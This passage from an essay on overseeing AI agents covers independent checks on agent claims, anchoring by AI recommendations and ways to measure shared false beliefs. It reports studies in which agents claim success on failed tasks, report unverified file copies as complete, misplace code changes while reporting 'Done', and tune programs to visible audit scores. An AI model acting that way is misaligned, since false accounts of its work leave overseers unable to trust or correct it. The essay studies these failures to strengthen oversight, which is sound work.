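The assistant had chosen the quotations but not written them, because they were word for word from web pages. An agent's own description of its evidence is much weaker support. A participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart and believed the log, though the cart in the browser held only two. The human-AI pairs in Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle study also made more mistakes when the Helper couldn't see the board.

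An agent that chooses the evidence also has some influence over what the overseer believes. A participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' research complained that citations led people down the agent's path and left them unable to check it against other sources. The overseer should therefore see the agent's raw evidence and some evidence that the agent didn't select.

### Seeing the conclusion first

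Several experiments have tested whether an AI system's conclusion affects how people judge the evidence. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some had no AI help, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with AI tools but got no recommendation.

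The researchers measured how much evidence people needed before they accepted a theme. If H is the share of real themes a person accepts and F is the share of false ones, the threshold is

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. A lower c means that the person says yes more readily. Recommendations lowered c by 0.19, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation made no significant difference.

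People who saw recommendations accepted themes on weaker evidence, and knowing more about the task didn't prevent this. A study that measured only accuracy would have missed the effect, because overall accuracy was about the same in every group. If engineers approve backups in the same way, recommendations would lead them to approve more bad backups and reject fewer good ones. When a wrong approval can destroy data, the harm from the extra bad approvals outweighs the benefit of fewer wrong rejections.

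The order in which people read information also matters. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people rated products after reading both customer reviews and an AI summary. The summary influenced them more when they read it before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. People often underestimated how much the summary had swayed them. Opinions about products have no right answer, so the experiment measured influence rather than error.

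*Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports a similar effect on numerical estimates, which do have right answers. It compared people who saw a misleading number before the relevant information with people who saw it afterwards. On average, estimates were 51% of the way from the misleading number to the truth when people saw that number first, and 68% of the way when they saw it last.

An overseer who wants an independent opinion should therefore look at the evidence and write down an answer before reading the agent's conclusion. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this, along with asking people to give reasons whether they agree or disagree. The engineer can also decide what would count as a good backup before the agent starts, such as 41 tables with the same number of rows as the original. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) uses this kind of commitment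 in a social science workflow, where researchers make key decisions before they can see the results, but it doesn't measure how the researchers behave.

People don't always stick to an answer they have written down. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimates and then revised them with AI advice. The advice had almost as much weight in their final estimates as their own first judgements, whether or not it was an improvement, and it seemed to influence them more under time pressure. But the written answer still records the disagreement, so someone can investigate it before the expert's change of mind hides it.

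This takes time. Benk and Miller's participants spent an average of 48.5 seconds on each puzzle when they explored the evidence without a recommendation, and 28.9 seconds when they were just given one. An engineer can't do this for every action in a long task, so it makes sense to save it for steps that are hard to undo, such as deleting the old copy. Even then, the engineer has to look at the archive itself, not just the tool's success message.

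## How can a check be made independent of the agent's account?

Opening the archive is better than reading the agent's report, but it isn't fully independent if the engineer opens it with a command the agent wrote. A check is independent to the extent that whatever would mislead the agent would not also mislead the check. Six questions help to find the remaining links between the two:

1. What does the check observe? At Three Mile Island, the light on the panel showed the command to the valve, not the valve's position.
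2. Does that observation share a source with the agent's? The Royal Majesty's alarm compared two positions that both came from the same compass and speed readings.
3. Who chose and wrote the test? An agent that has misunderstood a task can write a test containing the same misunderstanding.
4. Does the check look again after time has passed? A repair can pass a test and fail a second later, as happened in Incident-Arena.
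5. What does the check itself assume about the system? A script that counts a database's tables assumes that it has connected to the right database.
6. What happens when the check disagrees with the agent? The leak-detection software at Marshall raised an alarm, but the analysts could dismiss it and the operators could restart the pumps.

### Five checks on one backup

The table applies these questions to five ways of checking the backup, from the weakest to the strongest.

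| Check | What it observes | A bad backup it would miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's statement | What the agent believes, or at least reports | Any failure the agent hasn't noticed | Almost nothing |
| The tool's exit code | Whether the program ended without signalling an error | An empty archive from a program that ran to its end | Almost nothing |
| The archive's size | The number of bytes on the disk | A full-sized archive of the wrong data | A few seconds, plus the work of deciding which sizes are normal |
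| A restore on a clean machine | Whether the archive can produce a working database | An archive that lacks one table | A spare machine and perhaps an hour |
| A comparison with the source, by a process the agent can't edit | Whether the restored data match the original | An error that was already in the original | The cost of a restore, plus a heavy load on the live database and a script that someone must maintain |

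The agent's statement adds no new observation of the archive, and a confident statement isn't much better than a plain one. In *Self-Reports Are Not Verification*, Pan, Zhou and Hu (2026) had three small language models search for a hidden word and state the chance that each guess would rank among the 100 closest words. The models overstated their success by factors of 4.8 to 9.3. These were predictions rather than reports of finished work, but they show that a stated probability can mean little until someone compares it with results.

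An exit code is a number that a program returns when it ends, and zero conventionally means success. Engineers often send a backup tool's output straight into a compression program, and many systems then return only the compression program's exit code by default. If the backup tool fails at once, the compression program successfully compresses the empty input and returns zero, so the failed backup looks like a success.

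The archive's size would reveal that failure, because the file would be far smaller than last night's. But if the tool had failed before replacing last night's file, the old archive would still be there at its usual size, so the engineer would also need to check the file's date. The engineer also couldn't tell from the size whether the archive held the live shop's orders or a test database of similar size.

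Restoring a backup tests whether the engineer can recover the data from it. The restore should be done on a clean machine because the original one may supply something the archive lacks. For example, if the archive is encrypted and the only key is on the old server, a restore will work on that server but will be impossible once the server is gone. If the agent runs the restore and reports that it worked, the engineer is still relying on the agent's statement, though about a better test.

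To compare the archive with the original, the engineer or a colleague writes a script that counts the rows in each table and computes a checksum, a short number that almost certainly changes if the data change. The script runs under an account the agent can't alter, and it finds both copies without using addresses from the agent. It should compare the archive with a snapshot of the original from the moment of the backup. Otherwise, every order customers have placed since then will look like a row missing from the archive.

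Even a script that compares the copy with the original can't detect an error in the original. If a bug erased half the customers' addresses before the copy was made, both will lack the same addresses and the script will report a perfect match.

#### How much checking is worthwhile?

The earlier formula for deciding whether to check, p × d × L > c, also works for adding a stronger check to a weaker one. In that case, d is the share of failures that only the stronger check would find. Suppose one backup in 1,000 is bad and losing the data would cost $50,000. A size check finds 60% of bad archives, and a restore finds those and another 30%. Adding the restore is then worth

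0.001 × 0.3 × $50,000 = $15

If the full comparison finds a further 9%, it is worth $4.50 more, which probably wouldn't cover the engineer's time. For a database worth $5 million, it would be worth $450.

These figures apply just before the deletion. On an ordinary night, the original still exists, so a bad archive causes a loss only if the original also fails before the next good backup. A team could reasonably check the archive's size every night and restore it only when someone wants to delete something.

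### What a view of the system adds

*When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026) compared a very similar series of checks on a live data service that stores files at several sites, where changes take time to spread. Agents running on seven models had to copy a file to a named site within 30 seconds and confirm that it had arrived. The copy arrived in time in 33 of 56 ordinary runs.

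| Check | Failed copies accepted (of 23) | Successful copies not accepted (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 21 | 9 |
| No alarm from the service or the agent's calls to it | 14 | 1 |
| A language model that read the transcript | 0 | 20 |
| One look at the target site when the agent reported | 1 | 0 |
| Repeated looks until the deadline | 0 | 0 |

The last row is perfect by definition because the researchers used it as the standard for the others. A single look at the right place did well compared with a language model reading the whole transcript, which is the more interesting result.

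The agents had read information back from the service before 20 of their 21 false reports. In six cases, they saw nothing at the target site and reported success anyway. In five, they took the successful submission of the transfer job as proof that the file had arrived, and in four, they read the folder's total size instead of the file's size.

When the researchers delayed transfers by 35 seconds, every copy missed the deadline, yet the service's own signals looked healthy in 47 of 56 runs. A check that looked once at the target accepted none of these late copies. But when the task was to delete a file from every site, the same check accepted 9 of 16 deletions that had not met the requirement by the deadline. The transcript reader accepted no failed deletions because it accepted no deletions at all.

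Orzechowski and colleagues then used the repeated check to determine when a task was finished. If the file hadn't arrived, the system waited or had the agent try again. Of 112 copying runs, 109 ended in an accepted copy, and later observations contradicted none of them. The other three ended with an explicit statement that the result was unverified. For the two models with recorded charges, the extra work raised the cost by 5–17%. The check only counted bytes, so it would have accepted a damaged file of the right length.

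#### Checks that read only the conversation

Overseers often can't inspect the system directly, but a weaker check may still be worth using. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested one on simulated customer-service tasks for an online shop. After the agent finished, the same model read at most the last eight messages, without access to the shop's database, and decided whether to accept the result. It rejected 83 of 137 wrong outcomes (61%) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). False passes, which are wrong outcomes treated as complete, made up 58% of runs without the check and 21% with it. The check cost less than one cent extra per run.

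This verifier falls short on most of the six questions. It could catch only mistakes that left a trace in the messages. If the database had returned the wrong customer's record and the agent had refunded that customer, the conversation would have looked normal. The verifier also ran too late to prevent harm, since rejecting a result doesn't reverse a refund. In the backup example, it would be useful before the deletion and nearly useless afterwards. It was less precise on a small set of airline tasks, where it rejected 7 of 17 correct outcomes.

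A check also has to look at the final result, not just at signals about single actions, because a robot can close its gripper correctly and still be holding the wrong cup. *RUIBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots, reports that Claude Code claimed success at the end of 82% of its failed attempts, and Codex at the end of 71%. In one comparison, telling the agent whenever an action had failed reduced these false claims only from 87.5% to 81.2% of failed attempts.

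The agents already had the evidence to recognise many of these false claims. A fresh judge that saw only the final images they had received recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. The agents had made most of the claims without looking again.

A check can correct the agent's belief as well as the overseer's. In one set of tests in *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), the tool's response overstated how much of a job had been done. Checking the actual result raised the share of correct final claims by 52 percentage points, although this set had only 27 matched pairs. In the study's main tests of this kind, the check didn't help a GPT model that was already cautious about claiming success.

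### Tests that the agent writes itself

Agents now test their own work without being asked. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that work by typing commands into a computer. The researchers rebuilt the computer's state at the point when each agent first had a complete solution and ran the benchmark's official tests on that state. They could then compare the agent's own check with the test results.

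The agents checked their first complete solution 99.5% of the time. When they thought they had found an error, they were right 93% of the time. But they noticed only 61% of the wrong solutions, and when they found nothing wrong, the solution was correct only 52% of the time.

The 52% is partly a result of hard tasks, on which many first solutions were wrong. The likelihood ratio is a fairer measure of what a passed check is worth. Correct solutions passed the agents' checks 90% of the time, while wrong ones passed at most 39% of the time:

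0.90 / 0.39 ≈ 2.3

If the odds of a good backup were 4 to 1 beforehand, passing a check of this quality would raise them to about 9 to 1, or a 90% probability. That is useful but not enough to justify deleting the only other copy.

These checks were more useful for finding things to fix. The agents' success rate rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one. So an overseer has good reason to let agents test their own work, but much less reason to accept the work because it passed those tests.

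#### How self-written tests drift

The problem can grow if the agent keeps revising both its work and its tests. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, asked seven models to improve programs that play five Atari games. In each of ten rounds, the model could rewrite the program and the tests that judged it. The researchers also scored the programs in a hidden evaluation with slightly different conditions, such as the game sometimes repeating the previous move.

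All 35 final programs scored at least 70% on the models' own tests, but 15 of them did worse than random play in the hidden evaluation. During one run of the game Breakout, the real score rose to 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while the pass rate on the self-written tests stayed near 100%.

A program and its tests can share the same wrong assumption about the game, so this could happen without the models cheating.

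Guo and colleagues added a hidden audit that compared each new program with the current one, rejected it if it was clearly worse, and told the model only the verdict. In a small comparison that gave every method the same number of attempts, the final Breakout score averaged 15.4 with the audit, 13.9 when the model's own tests decided whether to accept a new program, and 7.7 when every new program was accepted. Most of the gain therefore came from being able to keep the old program, not from the audit's independence. The audit had a bigger advantage over the model's own tests in the main experiment, but the methods there didn't all get the same number of attempts.

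They also give a limit on what any rule can achieve if it uses only evidence the agent can see. Let α be the chance that the rule rejects a good version and β the chance that it accepts a bad one. Let D measure how different the visible evidence is for good and bad versions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely distinct). Then

α + β ≥ 1 − D

If D is 0.2, a rule that rejects only 10% of good versions must accept at least 70% of bad ones. Better reasoning about the same evidence can't lower this minimum, but a new observation of the system can.

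#### What to tell the agent about the check

Hiding the check's details from the agent seems to help. Five of the six models in Guo and colleagues' main Breakout experiment ended with worse programs when they could see the audit's scores, and the sixth did equally well either way. A model that knows the scores can adjust its program to suit the audit instead of the game.

Hiding the requirement from the agent can make failure more likely. When Orzechowski and colleagues told agents the exact condition their copy had to meet, failures fell from 23 to 8 in 56 runs, but the agents still reported six of those eight as complete. The engineer can therefore tell the agent that the archive must contain all 41 tables, but should leave the final count to a separate script.

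An agent that has to invent its own standard may unintentionally adjust it to fit its work. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes an agent whose hardware design had to produce the same picture as a hidden reference. The agent built its own model of the correct output and found a mismatch. It then compared frame 60 of its model with frame 40 of the design, got a difference of zero and concluded that the match was perfect. The official test rejected the picture. Anyone who read only that the difference was zero would have shared the agent's false belief.

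### When the check is wrong

A separate check can disagree with the agent because the check is mistaken. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, examined ten announcements on their own platform that a particular fix was now in the code. They searched the named file for the code described in each announcement, and four of the ten claims failed.

The four failures are less clear evidence against trusting claimed fixes than they first appear, because the described code turned up somewhere in every case. In two cases, it was in a different file from the one named. In another, it was in a file with the right name, but in a folder that the search didn't cover. The last failure couldn't be reproduced, because the code was within the area searched and the rule that had failed it was undocumented. The study shows that the announcements often gave the wrong location and that the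 search also made mistakes, but not that 40% of the fixes were missing. It also doesn't show that the code works, since nobody ran it.

Mistakes in a check matter more when the check can block actions. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) simulated projects in which a user asks for steps out of order, cancels some and mentions others again after they are finished. A gate outside the agent recorded which steps were done, cancelled or waiting for another step, and refused any action that conflicted with its record. With one model on ten-step projects, 38% of projects had no mistakes when the agent had only the conversation, compared with 98% when the gate was added.

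The researchers then put errors into the gate's record:

| Average errors in the record per project | Projects without a mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 0.8 | 72% |
| 1.9 | 41% |
| 6.5 | 6% |

The gate enforced its record just as strictly when the record was wrong. If the record wrongly listed a step as done, the gate blocked the agent from doing that step. An agent without a gate might at least have got that step right.

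A refusal can create a new false belief. With a smaller model, the gate refused 86 actions, and in 70 of those cases the agent's reply still read as though it had done the work, because the agent had written the reply before it learned of the refusal. When the gate reported the refusal in time for the agent to rewrite its reply, none of the 89 replies read that way. A gate should therefore show each refusal to both the agent and the overseer immediately.

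#### Choosing which mistakes to risk

*Goal-Autopilot* (2026) gives conditions under which an agent can never falsely declare success. Let g₁ to gₙ be the conditions that the checks test, and let G be the user's real goal. The guarantee needs three things:

- A check passes only if its condition is true.
- The system can declare success only after every required check has run and passed.
- The conditions together guarantee the goal, so that g₁ ∧ g₂ ∧ … ∧ gₙ ⇒ G.

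A declaration of success guarantees G if three requirements hold: each check passes only when its condition is true, the system declares success only when every check passes, and the conditions together imply G. Programmers can enforce the second requirement in code, but the first and third are claims about the world that could be wrong. For example, even if the backup archive restores and every row matches, the engineer may not be able to recover the data next year if the encryption key expires in June.

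The guarantee allows a check to reject good work but never to report a false success. This is sensible when the next step is to delete something, but not when waiting is the dangerous choice. Requiring perfect evidence before an agent can close a leaking valve could do more harm than a false alarm.

If the agent's report and the check disagree about the backup, the deletion should stop and the engineer should see both the report and the check's raw result. The engineer then needs an observation that could resolve the disagreement, such as opening the archive by hand. The agent may be right that the check script is broken, but its confidence in the backup is poor evidence for that.

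### People as independent checks

After Three Mile Island, US nuclear plants added an engineer called the shift technical advisor to their crews, an early example of an independent check by a person. The advisor does not operate the controls and so can check whether the crew's explanation fits all the readings.

Regulators soon had to decide how separate this person should be. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered letting a senior operator double as the advisor, the chairman of its reactor safety committee objected. In a letter to him, the NRC (1984) described his concern as the loss of an independent "diverse" perspective. The following year, the NRC allowed both arrangements. According to its *issue 134 rule degree and experience requirement*, a plant could keep a separate advisor or give both roles to a senior operator who had a suitable degree or a professional engineer's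 licence.

A separate advisor can lose independence when people get busy. The NRC's *Issue 175* describes concerns that plants gave advisors other duties during emergencies, which could interfere with their advice. A colleague who reviews an agent's work while rushing to meet the same deadline is in a similar position.

An advisor doesn't automatically have instruments of their own. At Three Mile Island, an advisor would have seen the same misleading light as the operators, but would have been better placed to interpret the evidence, for instance by taking the hot outlet pipe seriously. An advisor is therefore best suited to breaking a fixation on a wrong explanation.

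#### Separation in time and person

Some workplaces separate the two checks more completely. At a nuclear plant, for example, a second worker may check a valve's position after the first has left, so that neither can influence the other. In the hospital double checks, by contrast, the first nurse nearly always told the second something that could affect the answer.

A team could apply the same rule to the backup by having a colleague restore the archive the next morning. The colleague would work from a written procedure, without reading the agent's report or hearing what the engineer thinks. Using a different person removes one set of expectations, and the delay allows later faults to appear, such as a nightly clean-up job that deletes the new archive. The team has to keep the old copy for another day and pay for the colleague's time. It also gains little if the procedure relies on the tool's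 success message.

#### Planting faults

Overseers lose the habit of looking when they rarely find anything. Airports deal with this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. A screener who spots one learns that it was a test, and the airport can see how many the screener misses.

An engineering team could do something similar by occasionally giving an overseer an approval request that relies on an empty archive. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands used this method to measure attention, but didn't test whether planting faults repeatedly improves it. In the flight-simulator experiments, more frequent faults didn't keep people alert, but variation in the automation's reliability did. Planted faults might therefore work better at irregular intervals than on a fixed schedule.

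Planted faults can also test automatic checks well. A comparison script that has passed every night for a year may be working, or it may be comparing the original database with itself. Giving it an empty archive would show which. The team should use copies for these tests and make sure that approving a planted request can't delete anything real. Too many drills could teach people to assume that a real failure is another test.

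### State that no check can settle

Some facts can't be checked because they leave no evidence. Suppose an agent accidentally publishes a password and removes it an hour later. A check can confirm that the password is no longer on the page, but there may be no record of whether a stranger copied it. The safe response is to treat the answer as unknown and change the password. A dashboard that shows only green and red can't show that an answer is unknown. Orzechowski and colleagues' system had a separate verdict, "not determined", for when it couldn't read enough evidence, and it never counted a failed attempt to read the evidence as a success.

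In other cases, the evidence needed for a check arrives only after the agent has acted. An agent might change a company's year-end tax calculation in July, when the real figures won't exist until January. Tests on last year's figures would help, but they would miss a rule that changes between the two years. The best protection may be to keep the action reversible until the evidence arrives. For the backup, this could mean keeping the old copy for 90 days, which takes up storage but allows time for an ordinary restore request to reveal a bad archive.

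The overseer, the agent and the checker may also all be looking for the wrong thing. In *StateAct*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) built a final check for agents doing long tasks on a desktop computer. The check had access to the user's instruction and the files, but not to the agent's messages or plan. In one run, it found that only 8 of 14 calendar events had been saved. But it accepted 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it.

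Only 14 of the errors the check accepted were of the kind it was meant to catch, such as output in the wrong place. Most of the others involved wrong values or misread instructions. Hiding the agent's account from the check had removed one source of shared error. But when the check worked out the answer again from the same documents, it tended to interpret them as the agent had and reach the same wrong result.

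Writing the check separately doesn't make it fully independent. For *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026), researchers wrote a checking program that shared no code with the system under test and used a different programming language. They note that this reduces shared errors, but the checker still depends on the written specification that both programs follow.

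The strongest backup check can fail in the same way. Suppose the engineer, the agent and whoever wrote the comparison script all believe that the database holds all the shop's data, when the product photographs are actually in a folder on the old server. The archive restores on a clean machine, every row matches, and the agent wipes the server. If the team had first run the whole shop from the restored copy, somebody would probably have noticed that the product pages had no photographs.

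## How can shared false beliefs be measured?

When a human and an AI agent share a false belief, comparing their beliefs with each other will not reveal it, so a researcher has to ask each what it believes and compare both answers with the actual state of the system. Human-factors researchers have questioned people this way since the late 1980s, though mostly to measure how much they know rather than which errors they share.

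### Stopping the task to ask

The best-known method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed for fighter pilots. The researcher freezes a simulation at a random moment and blanks the displays. Participants answer questions about the situation at that moment without talking to one another, and then the simulation resumes. The researcher scores the answers against ground truth, usually the simulator's data. An answer can count as right if it falls within a set margin, for example within 10 mph of an aircraft's true speed.

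The questions cover all three levels of situation awareness. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025), participants ran a simulation that included pumping fuel between tanks. A level 1 question might be whether a certain pump was on, and a level 2 question might be whether a tank's fuel was rising or falling, which depends on how several pumps interact. After each trial, the researchers drew 18 yes-or-no questions from a bank of 91, so participants could not easily prepare for particular ones.

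Yes-or-no questions suited that study, which needed an overall score for each person, but they are a poor way to find shared errors. Two people who both get such a question wrong must have given the same answer, and two people guessing at random would do this on a quarter of the questions. A question such as "How many tables does the archive hold?" allows many wrong answers, so two people are less likely to give the same one by chance.

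There is some evidence that freezing the task to ask people questions works better than asking them afterwards. *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems* compared freeze questions with ratings after the trial and with interviews. Only the answers to the freeze questions correlated significantly with how well people did on a planning task.

### Scoring pairs in a rescue exercise

Saner and colleagues used SAGAT to compare people with one another. They studied 17 trainees practising rescues at a US military centre, including saving the crew of a capsized fishing boat. The trainees worked in four separate teams, one meant to act as a hub for the others, and changed teams between scenarios. The organisers gave news of each incident to one team, and the trainees had to pass it on.

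The researchers stopped each of the five scenarios three times and asked the same seven questions. The first was how many incidents the trainee knew of. The others were about details, such as how many people needed rescue and how much danger they were in.

Simply averaging the answers would overstate what a trainee knew, because it would hardly penalise someone who imagined an extra incident. Saner and colleagues therefore left the first question out of the average and used it to scale the rest:

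true score = accuracy on the details × (1 − |incidents reported − actual incidents| / actual incidents)

If a trainee reported four incidents when there were three, the score would be multiplied by 0.67. The average score fell from 0.27 to 0.21.

For each of the 136 possible pairs of trainees, the researchers compared the two people's accuracy on each question, p₁ and p₂:

similarity = 1 − |p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂)

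The average shared score was 0.60, which fell to 0.40 after an adjustment for both people's errors about the number of incidents.

The formula compares two people's accuracy rather than their answers. If both are 20% accurate on a question, their similarity is 1, even if they got different parts right. If one is 80% accurate and the other 40%, their similarity is only 0.67, although they know far more than the first pair. Saner and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can't separate people's agreement with each other from their agreement with the truth. They also gave partial credit without recording exactly what each error was, so they could not count shared errors.

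Saner and colleagues had expected pairs closer to the hub to have higher shared scores. They did in the first scenario, but pairs further from the hub scored higher in the last scenario and overall. The researchers suggest that the other teams may have passed news directly among themselves. The 136 pairs came from only 17 people, and a high score may mean only that two people were equally inaccurate, so the result is weak evidence about whether a central source, such as a shared dashboard, helps people reach the same understanding.

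### Asking the engineer and the agent

Studies of people working with AI usually question only the people. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025), for example, researchers paused a game 12 times to ask each participant where the human and the agent were on the map and how much health each had left. They did not report asking the agent. Lou and colleagues observe that the field has largely evaluated such teams by measuring only the humans, and they list measuring an AI system's awareness as an open problem. The following method is therefore a proposal.

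Before the agent starts work, someone other than the engineer writes questions about the system, such as how many tables the archive holds and which server is live. At a random moment, the researchers pause the agent, save a snapshot of the system and hide the engineer's screen. The engineer answers from memory. A copy of the agent answers the same questions without tools. The researchers then discard the copy so the questions can't influence the real run. A third person reads the true answers from the snapshot.

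This gives three columns of answers, which the researchers can sort into Jones and Endsley's five outcomes. SAGAT encourages people to guess, but a guess isn't a belief, so both parties should be free to say "don't know". That answer counts as wrong, but it doesn't count as a match even when both parties give it.

The table gives invented results for 20 questions in two sessions. In the first, the engineer looks at the system from time to time. In the second, the engineer reads only the agent's summaries.

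| Outcome | Engineer looks at the system | Engineer reads only summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 12 | 12 |
| Only the engineer right | 3 | 0 |
| Only the agent right | 2 | 1 |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 1 | 1 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 2 | 6 |
| **Agreement rate** | 14/20 = 70% | 18/20 = 90% |
| **Accuracy rate** (right answers out of 40) | 29/40 = 72.5% | 25/40 = 62.5% |
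| **Shared-error rate** | 2/20 = 10% | 6/20 = 30% |

Agreement rises by 20 percentage points from the first session to the second, while accuracy falls by 10. A team that tracked only agreement would conclude that the summaries were helping. When the overseer and the agent agree, they are wrong one time in seven in the first session and one time in three in the second.

Twenty questions are too few to show that the sessions really differ. Even if the answers were independent, 6 shared errors out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate of about 15% to 52%, and 2 out of 20 with about 3% to 30%. In practice, one mistake, such as confusing two servers, could cause several wrong answers. Researchers would need many stops across many tasks, and they should report results for the most important questions separately.

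### What can distort the answers

Asking an engineer how many tables the archive holds may prompt them to open it and check. The evidence on whether SAGAT changes people's behaviour is mixed. When six former fighter pilots flew 90 simulated missions, neither pausing the missions for questions nor the expectation of pauses significantly affected how many aircraft they shot down or lost. But a later comparison of questioning methods found that pausing the task and blanking the displays both affected people's awareness and workload.

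Neither result provides much evidence about an engineer who can check the answer afterwards. Researchers could mix the important questions with many others, or ask them only once, just after the engineer approves the deletion but before it runs. They could then treat everything the engineer does after the first stop as possibly affected by the questions.

Measuring people without questioning them would avoid the problem, but it is difficult. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded heart rate, breathing and gaze while people checked an agent's code. Heart and breathing measures did not differ reliably between silent defects that people fixed and those they missed, and gaze was not a dependable sign either. Asking people how thoroughly they had checked worked better. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed another, and they rated their checking as more thorough for the one they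 fixed, by an average of 0.93 points on a five-point scale. These ratings may help identify careless checking, but they don't reveal what someone believes about the code.

An agent may form an answer when it is questioned rather than report a belief it already held. Asked whether the archive contains the data, the copy might consider the matter for the first time and reply that nobody has verified it, although the original was about to delete the old database. It is therefore useful to compare the copy's answer with what the original does next. If the original deletes the database, it is acting as though the backup is good despite the copy's answer, and researchers should record the conflict. They could also question several copies and, as in the MASK benchmark, record no belief if the answers are inconsistent.

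The third column can also be wrong or incomplete. Saner and colleagues asked only seven questions, partly because they had to get the correct answers from a coordinator who was also feeding incidents into the exercise. A snapshot of a computer can supply the answers to many more questions, but only about what the system recorded.

Researchers can miss a shared false belief if their record of the true state has the same fault as the belief. If they had taken the Royal Majesty's GPS position as the truth, they would have scored both the officers and the autopilot as right about the ship's position until it ran aground. Researchers can avoid this by checking their record against an independent source, or by planting the fault themselves so that they know the true state.

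### The dispute over situation awareness

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, question whether ideas of this kind belong in science, using complacency as their main example. They argue that such terms replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no evidence could refute these ideas, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to describe.

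The same objection applies to situation awareness. If an investigator says that a crew flew into a mountain because they had lost situation awareness, and the only evidence of the loss is the crash, the explanation adds nothing. Such explanations can still do harm, since prosecutors have won at least one conviction by arguing that an operator had neglected a duty to maintain situation awareness. Dekker and Hollnagel propose paying less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to how people perform.

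Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that a large body of experiments supports the concept of situation awareness. They argue that researchers can measure it in several ways, that it is distinct from performance, and that evidence can refute claims about it. For example, if a researcher predicts that engineers who read only summaries will make more errors about the archive, the engineers' answers to freeze questions can prove the prediction wrong.

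*Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems* gives some support to each side. Answers given during freezes were linked to performance, which supports the reply. But the three methods it compared did not correlate significantly with one another, which suggests that they measured different things under the same name.

Comparing three columns of answers avoids much of this dispute because it requires no score for awareness. It shows that two parties gave the same wrong answer, but researchers still have to find out why, for example by checking whether both relied on the tool's success message. Studying performance alone, as Dekker and Hollnagel prefer, would not distinguish an engineer who approves the deletion because of a false belief from one who approves it with no belief about the archive.

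### What current studies record

Several recent benchmarks and studies record two of the three columns:

| Study | Agent's account | What it was compared with | Person's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Final report | Files the agent had read; planted defects | Not recorded |
| Fu and colleagues | Declaration that a fault is repaired | The running software | Not recorded |
| *Model Cards for AI Teammates* | Not recorded | Positions and health in the game | Answers during pauses |
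| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code and messages | Planted defects | Confidence that the code met every requirement |
| Poelitz and colleagues | Agreement that the puzzle was solved | The target pattern | Agreement that the puzzle was solved |

The last two come closest to recording all three. But Dissanayake and colleagues did not ask the agent the same question, and in the puzzle study, agreeing to move on was not proof of belief.

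Some benchmarks don't compare the agent's account with the state of the system. Smyth and colleagues mention SPADE-Bench, which compares an agent's stated plan with its actions, and BS-Bench, which tests whether agents obey an instruction to open files one at a time.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) compares agents' reports with the resulting code. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but it had put the changes on a different branch (a separate line of work) from the one the developer's request concerned. The comparison can't show whether the developer believed the report or noticed the mistake at once.

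With little extra work, researchers could use existing benchmarks to test whether people believe agents' false reports. They could show people the agents' final reports and ask a few specific questions, such as "Which branch contains the changes?" or "Did the agent read every file?" The benchmark already contains the true answers. Readers with no stake in the project might be more or less trusting than its real overseer, but their answers would show how often a false report leads to a false belief. To count shared false beliefs, the researchers would also have to ask a copy of the agent the same questions, since an agent that wrote a false report may not have believed it.
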